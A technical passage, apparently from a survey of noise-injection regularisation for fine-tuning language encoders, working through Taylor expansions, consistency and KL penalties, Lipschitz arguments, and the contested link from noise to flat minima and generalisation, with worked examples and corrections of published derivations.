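Bishop's main result is that the residual term can be dropped. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, the function that minimises the squared error predicts the average label for each input. Small noise changes this function only by order σ². The average residual at the minimum is then also of order σ², and the residual term is itself multiplied by σ², so it is of order σ⁴. Individual residuals can still be large, as long as they average out at each input. This leaves the slope term, a Tikhonov regulariser, which penalises squared derivatives of the learned function.

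The equivalence is looser than the paper's title suggests. A term that is zero at a minimum can still have a gradient there, which moves the minimum. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the whole number line, the true label is sin x and the network can represent any function. Training with noise of σ = 0.1 then gives 0.995 sin x, whereas training with the slope penalty gives 0.990 sin x, so the penalty flattens the curve about twice as much. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) is more cautious than Bishop's paper and concludes that the penalties from input noise are related to those of regularisation methods but distinct from them.

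In fine-tuning, however, a training set of a few thousand texts rarely contains the same text with several labels, so there is little to average over for each text, but the model is large enough to fit every label. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2023) proved in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* that the residual term stops mattering in this case, too, as the noise shrinks. Many settings of the weights fit all the labels, and the residual is zero at each of them, so only the slope term distinguishes between them at order σ². They added noise to the weights, but the same reasoning works for noise on a representation if the second derivatives stay bounded.

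The theorem requires a loss with a single finite minimum, such as squared error. Cross-entropy doesn't have one because the logits can keep growing. The theorem also describes the end of training, but residuals are large early on, and a three-epoch run may not get far past that stage.

*Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) applies Bishop's argument to a diffusion model, which learns to predict the noise mixed into an image. Conditioning noise is separate noise, added to the embeddings that steer the image generator. The prediction target doesn't depend on these embeddings, so the average residual at the optimum is zero for every embedding, and Bishop's condition holds almost by construction. A sentence's similarity score, by contrast, depends entirely on its representation.

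Rifai and colleagues also compared input noise with an explicit slope penalty, the squared Jacobian norm. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the test error was 1.82% for a plain network, 1.33% with noise, and 1.31% with the penalty. On USPS, another set of digits, both methods reduced the error from 5.74% to 4.85%. This is good evidence that the slope term accounts for most of the benefit of noise in small networks. Combining the two methods reduced the error further, to 1.19% on MNIST and 4.6% on USPS, so they may not be fully interchangeable.

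How small the noise must be for the Taylor formula to apply depends on the network. *Noise Injection* (Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron, 1997) describes averaging over Gaussian noise as the same operation as heat diffusion, which blurs the loss as a function of the input. The Taylor formula captures only the start of this blurring, and its accuracy depends on how smooth the network is everywhere, not just at the training points. The length of the noise vector matters more than σ. With 1,024 entries and σ = 0.05, a typical noise vector has length 1.6.

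### The consistency penalty and the LNSR claims

A consistency penalty compares f(x + ε) with f(x) instead of with the label, so no residual appears. For a single output,

f(x + ε) − f(x) ≈ Jε + ½ εᵀHε.

In the square of this expression, the product of Jε and εᵀHε contains three noise factors and averages to zero. The square of ½ εᵀHε contains four. For Gaussian noise, ε_i⁴ averages to 3σ⁴ and ε_i²ε_j² averages to σ⁴ when i and j differ. Adding up all the combinations gives

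E[(f(x + ε) − f(x))²] ≈ σ²‖J‖² + (σ⁴/4) [ (tr H)² + 2‖H‖² ].

Hua and colleagues analyse LNSR in the same way, and their Claim 1 is meant to be this formula. They print

(σ²/4) [ 4‖J‖² + (tr H)² + ‖H_off‖² ],

where H_off is H with zeros on its diagonal. The formula contains two errors. The curvature terms should have a factor of σ⁴, as they do in the paper's own proof, but the final line puts σ² in front of everything. The proof also miscounts the fourth moments. It uses σ⁴ instead of 3σ⁴ for the average of ε_i⁴, and counts each off-diagonal square once where the expansion produces it twice.

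With J = 0.5, H = 4 and σ = 0.1, the correct penalty is 0.0025 + 0.0012 = 0.0037, but the printed formula gives 0.0425. Restoring the σ⁴ lowers this to 0.0029, which still includes only a third of the correct curvature term. The wrong power of σ is the more serious error. At σ = 0.05, it makes the curvature term 400 times as large, relative to the slope term, as it is in the proof.

The corrected formula still omits a term of order σ⁴ that involves the product of the slope and the third derivatives, and this term can be negative. For f(x) = sin x at x = 0, the slope is 1 and the curvature is 0, so the formula gives σ², but the true average is about σ² − σ⁴. Hua and colleagues' conclusion that LNSR limits the curvature therefore holds only when third derivatives are small.

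Hua and colleagues' main point still holds. The penalty's leading term is σ²‖J‖², which needs no label and can never be negative because it is an average of squares. They are also right that LNSR takes less computation than the method of Rifai and colleagues, which penalises the Jacobian at a noisy input. That method requires differentiating a derivative, while LNSR needs only a second forward pass.

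LNSR builds its in-manifold noise from the differences between a token's embedding and its nearest neighbours. In Claim 2, Hua and colleagues state that this noise is approximately a standard Gaussian within the manifold, so that the analysis above applies in fewer dimensions. The noise stays within the space that the neighbours span, but it need not be equally strong in every direction, because their algorithm makes the difference vectors perpendicular without giving them equal lengths. For an embedding (1, 1, 0) with neighbours (2, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 0), the perpendicular vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), so the noise is twice as strong along the second axis as along the first. This difference does not appear in the proof because it uses coordinates in which every vector has length 1.

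To leading order, the in-manifold penalty is σ² Σ_j (J·d_j)², where the d_j are the perpendicular vectors. It penalises slope only towards neighbouring words, and more heavily where the d_j are long. This is arguably more sensible than penalising slope in all 1,024 directions, but it differs from the penalty described in the claim.

### Classification and the KL penalty

For a classifier, let z be the logits, p the predicted probabilities and y the label as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is p − y. Its second derivatives form the matrix

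A = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

with p_k(1 − p_k) on the diagonal and −p_j p_k off it. For p = (0.9, 0.1), the diagonal entries are 0.09 and the others −0.09. The label does not appear in A.

Now let J have one row of derivatives for each logit, and let H_k be the representation Hessian of logit k. The same expansion gives

E[loss] ≈ clean loss + (σ²/2) [ tr(JᵀAJ) + Σ_k (p_k − y_k) tr H_k ].

The added loss again has a slope term, which is never negative, and a residual term, which can be negative. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) keeps both in its derivation. *Loop Dropout* (2026), which studies language models that reuse their layers, makes the same split for noise on the gates that control each pass, but moves the residual term into the remainder.

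Neglecting the residual term may be reasonable. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, added noise at every layer of networks with 256 units per layer, and found that the slope terms outweighed everything else at the start of training. Networks trained without noise but with the slope terms added to the loss had similar test losses to networks trained with noise. These networks were small and trained from scratch, though, so the residual term may matter more in a pretrained transformer. Each noisy layer contributes its own slope term, so HyPe's noise adds 24 of them in BERT-large.

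*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the embeddings of special tokens in generative models. It gives the extra loss as σ²/2 times the trace of the loss's Hessian with respect to those embeddings, and interprets this as a penalty on high curvature. That interpretation is right for the slope term, but where the model has not yet fitted an example, the trace can be negative and the noise can push the model towards a more curved function.

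For the consistency penalty, suppose the noise shifts the logits by δ. When the shift is small, KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ δᵀAδ, and KL(Q‖P) has the same leading term. The symmetric KL is then about δᵀAδ. Since δ is roughly Jε, its average over the noise is

E[KL_S] ≈ σ² tr(JᵀAJ).

In the earlier example, noise moved the logits from (2.0, 0.5) to (1.6, 0.7). The approximation gives 0.0537, below the exact value of 0.0640. For a shift 100 times smaller, the two agree to two significant figures.

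The KL penalty contains the same slope term as noise in the task loss, but not the residual term. If both methods add the same noise at the same place, a symmetric KL penalty with weight ½ matches that slope term. When the logits depend linearly on the noisy vector, the one-directional penalty KL(P‖Q) has exactly the same average as the extra term in the task loss, at any noise size. *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles* (2014) proves this for logistic regression with zero-mean noise. Any difference between the two methods must therefore come from curvature in the layers between the noise and the logits, or from randomness in individual noise draws.

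### Confidence as a way to lower the penalty

The term tr(JᵀAJ) falls when the model becomes less sensitive to changes in its representation, which is the intended effect of the noise. It also falls when the model becomes more confident, because A shrinks towards zero as one probability approaches 1. In *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013), the penalty for noisy inputs to a logistic regression with weights β is proportional to p(1 − p)‖β‖², which favours small weights and probabilities far from ½.

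The small-noise formula overstates how much confidence reduces the extra loss. Larger weights push the logits apart, but they also amplify noise in the representation. Suppose the two logits of a classifier differ by 20, and noise in the representation changes this difference with a standard deviation of 10. The formula gives an extra loss of about 0.0000001. But the noise reverses the prediction in 2.3% of draws, often at a large loss, and the true extra loss is about 0.09. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) makes the corresponding point that under the quadratic approximation, the dropout penalty falls exponentially with confidence, but the exact penalty does not.

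The algebra also does not determine how training with noise will change a real network. In *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models*, Pandey, Chavan and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to attention logits, the raw scores that determine how much each token draws on the others. Here the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Jacobian of the attention weights. Its squared norm is 0.25 when attention is split equally between two tokens, 0.09 when it is split equally among ten, and 0 when it all goes to one. Putting all attention on one token would therefore remove the sensitivity, but attention became more diffuse in the vision-language model they examined.

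### Noise on the outputs

If the noise goes into a regression output instead of a representation, the expansion becomes exact and almost trivial:

E[(f(x) + ε − y)²] = (f(x) − y)² + σ².

The added σ² is a constant, so it has no effect on the average gradient. The noise still makes individual gradient steps more erratic, which can affect where training ends up. Adding ε to the prediction is the same as subtracting it from the label, so this is a form of label noise. An concluded that weak noise on the outputs cannot improve generalisation, and it had practically no effect in his simulations on one regression and one classification problem.

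Noise on a classifier's logits is not quite so inert, because the softmax is curved. Each logit is its own input here, so J is the identity matrix and the residual term disappears. The extra loss is

(σ²/2) tr A = (σ²/2)(1 − Σ_k p_k²).

With σ = 0.1, this gives:

- for p = (0.9, 0.1): 0.005 × (1 − 0.82) = 0.0009;
- for p = (0.6, 0.4): 0.005 × (1 − 0.52) = 0.0024.

The confident prediction has the smaller penalty even if it is wrong, because the penalty doesn't depend on the label. The effect is tiny at this noise scale. For p = (0.9, 0.1) with the first class correct, the noise makes the gradient that pushes the two logits apart about 0.7% stronger. If the second class is correct, the noise opposes the gradient of the task loss with less than a thousandth of its strength. Unlike noise added lower in the network, noise on the logits also doesn't train the encoder to be less sensitive to its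 input.

### Average and worst-case smoothness

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number K for which ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ K‖a − b‖ for every pair of inputs. For a differentiable function, it is the greatest stretch that the Jacobian produces in any direction at any input. Hua and colleagues link LNSR to this constant, while acknowledging that a lower average response to noise does not guarantee a lower maximum. (Their formula for the link is also missing a factor of d, the number of entries in x, because a Gaussian noise vector has an average squared length of dσ², not σ².)

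Random noise can penalise two functions equally even when their Lipschitz constants differ. Suppose both map 100 numbers to 100 numbers. The first stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and maps the other 99 to zero, while the second preserves every vector's length. The squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is 100 for both, so they receive the same penalty, but their Lipschitz constants are 10 and 1. The penalty is also averaged only over the training inputs, so a sharp change in the function between two of them adds nothing to it.

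For a two-class model the gap between random and adversarial noise is narrower than this suggests. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. Let g_i be the slope of that difference along entry i of the representation. For small perturbations, the symmetric KL penalty is then:

- p(1 − p) σ² Σ_i g_i², on average, with random noise;
- p(1 − p) ε² (Σ_i |g_i|)², with the worst perturbation that changes each entry by at most ε.

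Both penalties push the same slopes towards zero. When the slopes are equal and σ = ε, the ratio of the two penalties is the gap between SMART and R3F described earlier, which a larger penalty weight could close. When the slopes are unequal, the random penalty concentrates more on the largest ones. LNSR compares whole hidden states, so it is closer to the example with 100 numbers, where a random draw can easily miss a single sensitive direction.

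*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) treats the average as a useful measure in its own right, defining noise stability as the average of f(X)f(Y), where X is a Gaussian input and Y is a noisy copy of it. A function with high stability consists mostly of simple, low-degree terms. For small noise, the loss of stability is approximately proportional to the average squared slope, so this measure agrees with the slope term. A regulariser based on noise stability reduced the training needed to generalise on synthetic tasks by about 35%. This is evidence that average smoothness can help training, although the experiments did not involve fine-tuning pretrained encoders.

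### The argument for a 1-Lipschitz head

R4F adds a Lipschitz constraint to the head, on the theory that stable predictions will then imply stable representations. In their appendix, Aghajanyan and colleagues try to prove that the KL divergence between the representations before and after an update is at most the KL divergence between the corresponding outputs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Treat the representation as a random vector r with a probability density, and the head as a matrix W, so that the output is Wr.
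2. Use the change-of-variables formula to write the density of r as the density of Wr times |det W|.
3. Substitute this into the KL divergence between the old and new representations.
4. Scale W so that its largest singular value is 1. Then |det W| is at most 1, and removing it gives the inequality.

The change-of-variables formula requires a map that has a determinant and can be reversed. A head that maps 1,024 numbers to two meets neither requirement.

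The proof would still fail if the head W were square and invertible. Density is probability per unit of volume, and W changes densities and volumes by reciprocal factors, which cancel in the KL divergence. The appendix includes the factor for density but omits the one for volume. With both factors included, the two divergences are equal for any invertible W, so the scaling in step 4 has no effect on them. For example, if an update shifts a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 by one unit, the divergence is 0.5. A head that halves every number reduces the shift to 0.5 and the variance to 0.25, and the divergence is still 0.5.

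For a head that discards information, the correct inequality is the reverse. By the data-processing inequality from information theory, applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so the divergence between the outputs is at most the divergence between the representations. Suppose the representations follow a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and an update shifts them all by 3 in a direction that the head ignores. The divergence between the old and new representations is 3²/2 = 4.5, but the divergence between the outputs is zero.

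The constraint may still be useful for a different reason. The Jacobian of the logits is W times the Jacobian of the encoder, so without the constraint a model can lower the consistency penalty by shrinking W, without making the encoder less sensitive. Fixing the largest singular value of W at 1 prevents this, so lowering the penalty depends more on reducing the encoder's sensitivity.

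## Theory: the argument from noise to flat minima to better generalisation

Small noise on a representation favours functions that change slowly as the representation changes. The usual explanation for why this helps on new text goes through flat minima, in three steps:

1. Adding noise to a layer's input has the same effect as changing the layer's weights.
2. A model that tolerates the noise therefore tolerates changes to its weights, so it sits at a flat minimum.
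3. Models at flat minima generalise better.

The equation behind step 1 is exact. Steps 2 and 3 hold only under conditions that a fine-tuned transformer may not meet, and most theorems about noise and flatness concern noise in the weights rather than the representations.

### Noise on a vector as a change to the weights

Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, and e is the noise. Then

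W(h + e) = (W + W e hᵀ / ‖h‖²) h,

because hᵀh = ‖h‖². For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), with h = (3, 4) and e = (0.1, 0). The noise raises the first output by 0.1. Adding a matrix with the rows (0.012, 0.016) and (0, 0) to W has the same effect, since 0.012 × 3 + 0.016 × 4 = 0.1.

The added matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector, here h. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has about a million weights, but for a given h the noise corresponds to changes in at most 1,024 independent directions. The matrix also depends on the example. For the input (4, −3), adding the matrix above does not change the layer's output, because 0.012 × 4 − 0.016 × 3 = 0. Flatness, by contrast, concerns a single change to the weights that applies to every example.

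The dependence on the example matters less than it seems. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, write the noise as Ah, where A is a random matrix. Then W(h + Ah) = (W + WA)h, so the same change to the weights, WA, reproduces the noise on every example. They prove that a suitable random A gives each example noise that is equally likely to point in any direction, with a size proportional to the length of h. The noise on different examples is then correlated, but this does not change the expected training loss, which is an average over examples.

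However, the weight change WA is larger in some directions than in others. If W multiplies one input by 10 and another by 0.1, equal noise on both disturbs the first output 100 times as much as the second. The usual measure of sharpness, the trace of the Hessian with respect to the weights, counts changes to all weights equally. Noise on a layer's input therefore tests flatness more strongly in some directions than in others, and only in that layer's weights.

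Transformers complicate this further because they apply the same weights to every token. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and two tokens, both with value 1, and outputs w·1 − w·1. The output is zero for every w, so the loss is flat in w. Adding independent noise e₁ and e₂ to the two tokens still changes the output by w(e₁ − e₂).

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* that independent noise on each token corresponds to the flatness of an imaginary network with a separate copy of the weights for every token. In the example, with half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian trace is 2 for the imaginary network and 0 for the real one. If the model adds the two tokens instead of subtracting them, the imaginary network's trace is still 2, but the real one's is 4.

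Residual connections also make it harder to treat noise on representations as a change to the weights. Each transformer block adds its input directly to its output, so noise on the input also reaches the output directly. This path has no weights, so changing the block's matrices cannot in general reproduce the effect of the noise.

### From smooth functions to flat weights

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, derive the basic link between the two kinds of sensitivity. Let f be the model's output and g its gradient with respect to Wh. The chain rule gives

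∇_W f = g hᵀ and ∇_h f = Wᵀg.

The first has length ‖g‖‖h‖ and the second has length at most ‖W‖‖g‖, where ‖W‖ is the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Therefore

‖∇_h f‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖h‖) · ‖∇_W f‖.

If the model fits every training label exactly and the loss is half the mean squared error, the Hessian trace equals the average of ‖∇_W f‖² over the examples. A flat minimum then limits how much the predictions change when the input changes, provided that W isn't too large and h isn't too small.

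The argument for noise needs the opposite inequality, from a smooth function to flat weights:

‖∇_W f‖ ≤ (‖h‖ / s) · ‖∇_h f‖,

where s is the smallest factor by which Wᵀ stretches a vector. This s can be tiny or zero. For instance, the feed-forward network in BERT-large first expands each vector from 1,024 entries to 4,096. Its Wᵀ maps 4,096 numbers to 1,024, so g can point in at least 3,072 independent directions that Wᵀ sends to zero. The output can be very sensitive to these weights without being sensitive to the layer's input at all.

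Ma and Ying's direction also becomes weaker when several tokens share W. The length of h must then be replaced by the smallest singular value of the matrix of token vectors, which is zero if two tokens have identical vectors.

Ma and Ying found a strong correlation between the two kinds of gradient in a fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate and batch size, which are known to affect flatness. This is reasonable evidence that flatness and smoothness occur together under ordinary training, but much weaker evidence that directly making the function smoother will also lead to flatter minima.

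Noise can do the reverse. An example is a network with two weights, a and b, whose hidden value is ax and whose prediction is b·ax. It has to predict 1 when x = 1. The loss is half the squared error, and the noise added to the hidden value has standard deviation σ.

| Weights | Prediction | Hessian trace | Loss added by the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5σ² |
| a = 10, b = 0.1 | 1 | 100.01 | 0.005σ² |

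Training with noise favours the second setting, even though it is 50 times as sharp, because its hidden value is ten times as large and the same noise therefore matters less. Noise proportional to the hidden value, as in LNSR, favours neither setting because it adds the same loss to both. BERT also normalises its hidden vectors, which mostly prevents training from enlarging them to reduce the effect of noise, though the normalisation's learned scaling factors can still grow.

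A theorem by Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, does run from smoothness to flatness. Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of its inputs, and noise on embeddings is a close relative. They show that for a small change to the weights, each example has some change to its input with the same effect on the output. If the loss is low everywhere within a distance r of each training input, it is therefore also low for weight changes up to

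r · (smallest stretch of the input Jacobian) / (largest stretch of the weight Jacobian).

With r = 0.1 and stretches of 1 and 10, the guaranteed distance in the weights is 0.01. But noise is supposed to shrink the input Jacobian. If it cuts the smallest stretch from 1 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the guaranteed distance falls to 0.001, even though the minimum itself may be no sharper than before.

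Yoo and Yoon also compare the models that have zero loss on the original data with those that have zero loss on the augmented data. They prove that the least flat model of the augmented group is at least as flat as the least flat model of the original group. If flatness refers to the original data in both cases, this is nearly automatic. A continuous model with zero loss all around an input also has zero loss at the input, so the augmented group is a subset of the original one. The theorem does not determine which of these models training will find. (It also assumes zero loss under the augmentation, which is impossible with Gaussian noise when the data contain two different labels, because Gaussian noise can carry any input to any other.)

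Peng and colleagues connect flatness to activation sparsity, the tendency of trained transformers to leave most neurons in a feed-forward network at zero. They prove that the average number of active neurons equals a sharpness measure for the copied network divided by a quantity that combines the size of the layer's inputs with the size of the gradients on its activations. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, activations became sparser even though the sharpness measure rose, because the denominator rose faster. Sparse activations in a model trained with noise would therefore not be evidence of a flat minimum.

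### Why flat minima might generalise

The idea goes back to the 1990s. According to *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization* (Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues, 2022), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber observed that weights at a flat minimum need only low precision, and conjectured that this goes with good generalisation. A model whose weights need fewer digits is simpler in the sense that it has a shorter description.

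The two minima from the first section, with second derivatives of 1 and 100, illustrate this saving. If the loss may rise by 0.005, the weight can be off by 0.1 at the flat minimum but only by 0.01 at the sharp one. Specifying a weight between 0 and 10 this precisely means choosing one of 50 values at the flat minimum, which takes about 5.6 bits, and one of 500 at the sharp one, which takes about 9.0 bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also argued that a minimum should be equally flat for every weight, a condition that *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) brings up again. A low Hessian trace alone does not ensure equal flatness.

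PAC-Bayes bounds turn the intuition into a theorem. They bound the average test loss of a model whose weights carry random noise, and they charge for the distance between the noisy model and a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the training data. Pretrained weights are a natural centre for the prior in fine-tuning. Let r be the distance between the fine-tuned and the pretrained weights, T the Hessian trace at the fine-tuned weights, and M the number of training examples. If both distributions are Gaussian with standard deviation τ, the bound that Orvieto and colleagues use in their 2022 paper becomes approximately

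test loss ≤ training loss + ½τ²T + r²/(2λτ²) + ln(1/δ)/λ + λ/(2M).

It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and λ is a positive number that the user picks. The term ½τ²T is the rise in the training loss when the weights are noisy, and r²/(2λτ²) comes from the KL divergence between the two Gaussians. The best τ makes these two terms equal, and their sum is then r√(T/λ). (Strictly, τ must come from a list fixed in advance, which loosens the bound a little.)

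With RTE's 2,490 examples and illustrative values of λ = 1,000, δ = 0.05, r = 0.5 and T = 400, the terms add about 0.32 + 0.003 + 0.20 = 0.52 to the training loss, which is a weak guarantee for a loss that runs from 0 to 1. The bound also depends on how far the weights move from their pretrained values, not just on flatness. A method that cuts T to a quarter but moves the weights twice as far leaves r√(T/λ) unchanged. SMART's proximal term, which limits how far the model drifts, might therefore tighten the bound as much as any noise.

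*Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and Ju, 2023) proves a bound of this type for fine-tuning that grows with √(αr²/n), where n is the number of examples. α is an upper limit on the Hessian trace over all the weights considered and all the data, including test data, so a low trace at the final weights on the training set does not by itself make the bound small.

Ma and Ying instead derive smoothness from flatness, and generalisation from smoothness. If nearly every test input lies close to a training input and the function changes slowly, its error can't grow much between the two. That closeness is a strong assumption when the training set is a few thousand sentences, though it may be more plausible for their representations than for the raw text. But if this is why flat minima help, noise on representations can produce the smoothness directly, and the explanation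 no longer needs the flat minimum.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that sharpness can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) gives the construction for networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. Multiplying the weights of one layer by α and dividing those of the next by α leaves every prediction, and therefore the test error, unchanged, but can make the second derivatives arbitrarily large. The table with a and b above is an example with α = 10.

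This rescaling is not exact for BERT's feed-forward layers, which use a slightly different activation function. BERT's attention layers can be rescaled exactly, because multiplying the query weights and biases by 10 and dividing the key weights and biases by 10 leaves every attention logit unchanged.

The objection applies to step 2 as well as step 3. Smoothness with respect to the input depends only on the function, but the Hessian trace also depends on how the weights represent that function, so no amount of smoothness guarantees a small trace. *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) goes further and states that, under existing definitions, being a flat global minimum of an overparametrised ReLU network "has no meaning".

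In practice, training does not move freely among these equivalent settings. Zhang, Reid and colleagues found that after an artificial rescaling, further training quickly returned the sharpness to a typical value. Fine-tuning also starts from a particular set of weights, and a large rescaling would take the model far from them. The objection shows that sharpness is a poor description of a function in itself, but the sharpness of two fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained weights may still be comparable.

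In image classification experiments, Zhang, Reid and colleagues found that the correlation between flatness and generalisation was markedly worse with some optimizers than with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). One of those optimizers was Adam, which BERT's standard recipe uses.

Others have tried to repair the definition. Petzka and colleagues multiply the second derivatives by the weights themselves:

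κ = Σ_{s,t} ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ · tr H_{s,t},

where w_s is row s of a layer's weight matrix and H_{s,t} contains the second derivatives with respect to rows s and t. Rescaling whole layers leaves this "relative flatness" unchanged. In the example with a and b, it is 1 for either weight in both rows of the table. Rescaling single neurons can still change it, unless one first divides each feature by its spread over the training set.

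Adding noise to a layer's input also tests this weighted flatness. Petzka and colleagues prove that noise of length δ‖h‖ in a random direction adds about δ²κ/(2m) to the loss at a minimum, where m is the number of entries in h. Of the flatness results, this one applies most directly to noise in representations, at least when the layer receives a single vector per example, as a classification head does.

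The argument from κ to generalisation requires the correct label to stay the same in a neighbourhood of each training vector. When Petzka and colleagues moved the classes in synthetic data closer together until this assumption failed, the correlation between flatness and generalisation disappeared. On CIFAR-10, where the assumption held, relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap across 110 minima of a small image network than the Hessian trace or the norm of the weights did. The assumption is plausible for sentiment classification but less so for STS-B, where the correct score should change with the meaning.

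However, their bound on the generalisation gap is nearly useless at the size of BERT. It shrinks in proportion to |S|^(−2/(4+m)), where |S| is the number of training examples. With m = 1,024, this factor is 0.985 for RTE's 2,490 examples and 0.975 for MNLI's 392,702. Petzka and colleagues stress that this is a worst case over all reasonable data distributions.

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, goes further and treats all weight settings that a symmetry makes equivalent as a single point. Flatness in this reduced space again limits the average slope of the network's function with respect to its input, and a generalisation bound follows if the training data lie close enough to the test data. This answers the rescaling objection, but the implication still runs only from flatness to smoothness. Miyagawa checked the link between stable training and flatness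 on a network with ten hidden neurons and 25 examples, a much smaller setting than fine-tuning BERT.

### Flattest solutions that memorise

Rescaling produces sharp models that generalise, but this does not refute step 3, which requires only that every flat model generalises. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows that flat models can also fail to generalise.

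Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct label is the product of the first two. They study two-layer ReLU networks that fit the training set exactly, and ask whether those with the lowest Hessian trace classify new inputs correctly. They also train such networks with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an algorithm that computes each gradient at nearby weights chosen to raise the loss.

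| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM find a solution that generalises? |
|---|---|---|
| Without bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Bias terms allow the network to memorise the training set by devoting to each example a hidden neuron that responds only to that example. Wen and colleagues prove that such a network can be as flat as any solution while getting every unseen input wrong. With d = 30 and 100 training examples, it would be wrong on all but 100 of about a billion possible inputs. Another equally flat solution gets every input right, so flatness does not determine whether a solution generalises.

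Transformers have both bias terms and layer normalisation. With layer normalisation, SAM finds solutions that generalise well, even though some equally flat ones generalise badly. Something other than low sharpness must explain this, and Wen and colleagues don't know what. The same could be true of noise on representations, so a flatter minimum after training with noise would not by itself explain a better score. However, their experiments used toy problems and two-layer networks trained from scratch. A pretrained encoder starts with useful features, which may make memorising solutions harder to reach.

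### What noise in the weights does

For noise in the weights, the link to flatness is close to a matter of definition. If u is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every weight, the average of L(w + u) is about

L(w) + ½σ² tr ∇²L(w),

so training on the noisy loss penalises the Hessian trace. Orvieto and colleagues derive this penalty in their 2022 paper for a method that adds noise to the weights at one step and takes the same noise out again at the next. They prove that this method, on average, approaches points where the gradient of the penalised loss is small. If nobody removes the noise, the weights wander off at random instead.

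Orvieto and colleagues (2023) found a limit to this result. In very wide networks, adding noise to all the weights at once makes the output variance explode, so they recommend perturbing one layer at a time. HyPe perturbs the input of every layer, but no one has shown that its much smaller noise causes the same problem.

A penalty that exists on average may still have little effect in a real training run. Zhang, Li and Ju fine-tuned ResNet-34, a pretrained image network, with Gaussian noise on the weights. They compared this method with a two-sided version, which averages the gradients at w + u and w − u. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

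| Training | Aircraft | Indoor scenes | Retinal disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD without noise | 59.8 | 76.0 | 61.7 |
| Ordinary weight noise | 60.4 | 76.3 | 62.3 |
| Two-sided weight noise | 62.3 | 77.4 | 66.6 |

Ordinary noise improves on the results without noise by about one standard deviation or less. The two-sided version does clearly better but needs at least twice the computation.

A Taylor expansion for a single weight suggests why. The gradient at w + u is L′ + uL″ + ½u²L‴. The last term is useful because it pushes towards lower curvature. The middle term averages to zero, but with σ = 0.01 its typical size is 0.01L″, compared with only about 0.00005L‴ for the last term. Adding the gradient at w − u cancels the middle term and keeps the last.

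The same reasoning applies to noise on representations. HyPe puts a single random draw into the task loss, so its gradient contains a large random term of this kind, which averaging over e and −e would remove. R3F and LNSR put the noise in a consistency penalty, which depends on the square of the noise and so has no such term to cancel, although the penalty still varies from draw to draw.

Weight noise can also favour flat minima by making sharp ones unstable. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, prove this for quadratic losses. Take the loss ½λm², where m is the distance from the minimum and λ the curvature. Without noise, gradient descent with learning rate ρ lowers the loss only if λ is below 2/ρ. With one draw of noise of standard deviation σ per step, it lowers the expected loss only if

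λ < (2/ρ) · m² / (m² + σ²).

For ρ = 0.1, the limit is 20 without noise and 10 when σ equals m. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, image networks trained with weight noise, including a vision transformer, settled at lower sharpness and had higher test accuracy. Noise on representations also makes gradients more erratic, but the theorem does not cover it. Fine-tuning with Adam for three epochs also differs greatly from the long runs at a constant learning rate that this theory describes.

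### Label noise and the slow drift towards flatness

When a model has many more weights than it needs, a whole surface of settings fits the training data exactly. Ordinary gradient descent stops when it reaches this surface, but noise can keep the weights moving along it. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, work out where they go, for noise η that may enter the loss anywhere. For small learning rates and small noise, the weights drift along the surface towards lower values of

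½ Σ_i ∂²L/∂η_i², evaluated at η = 0.

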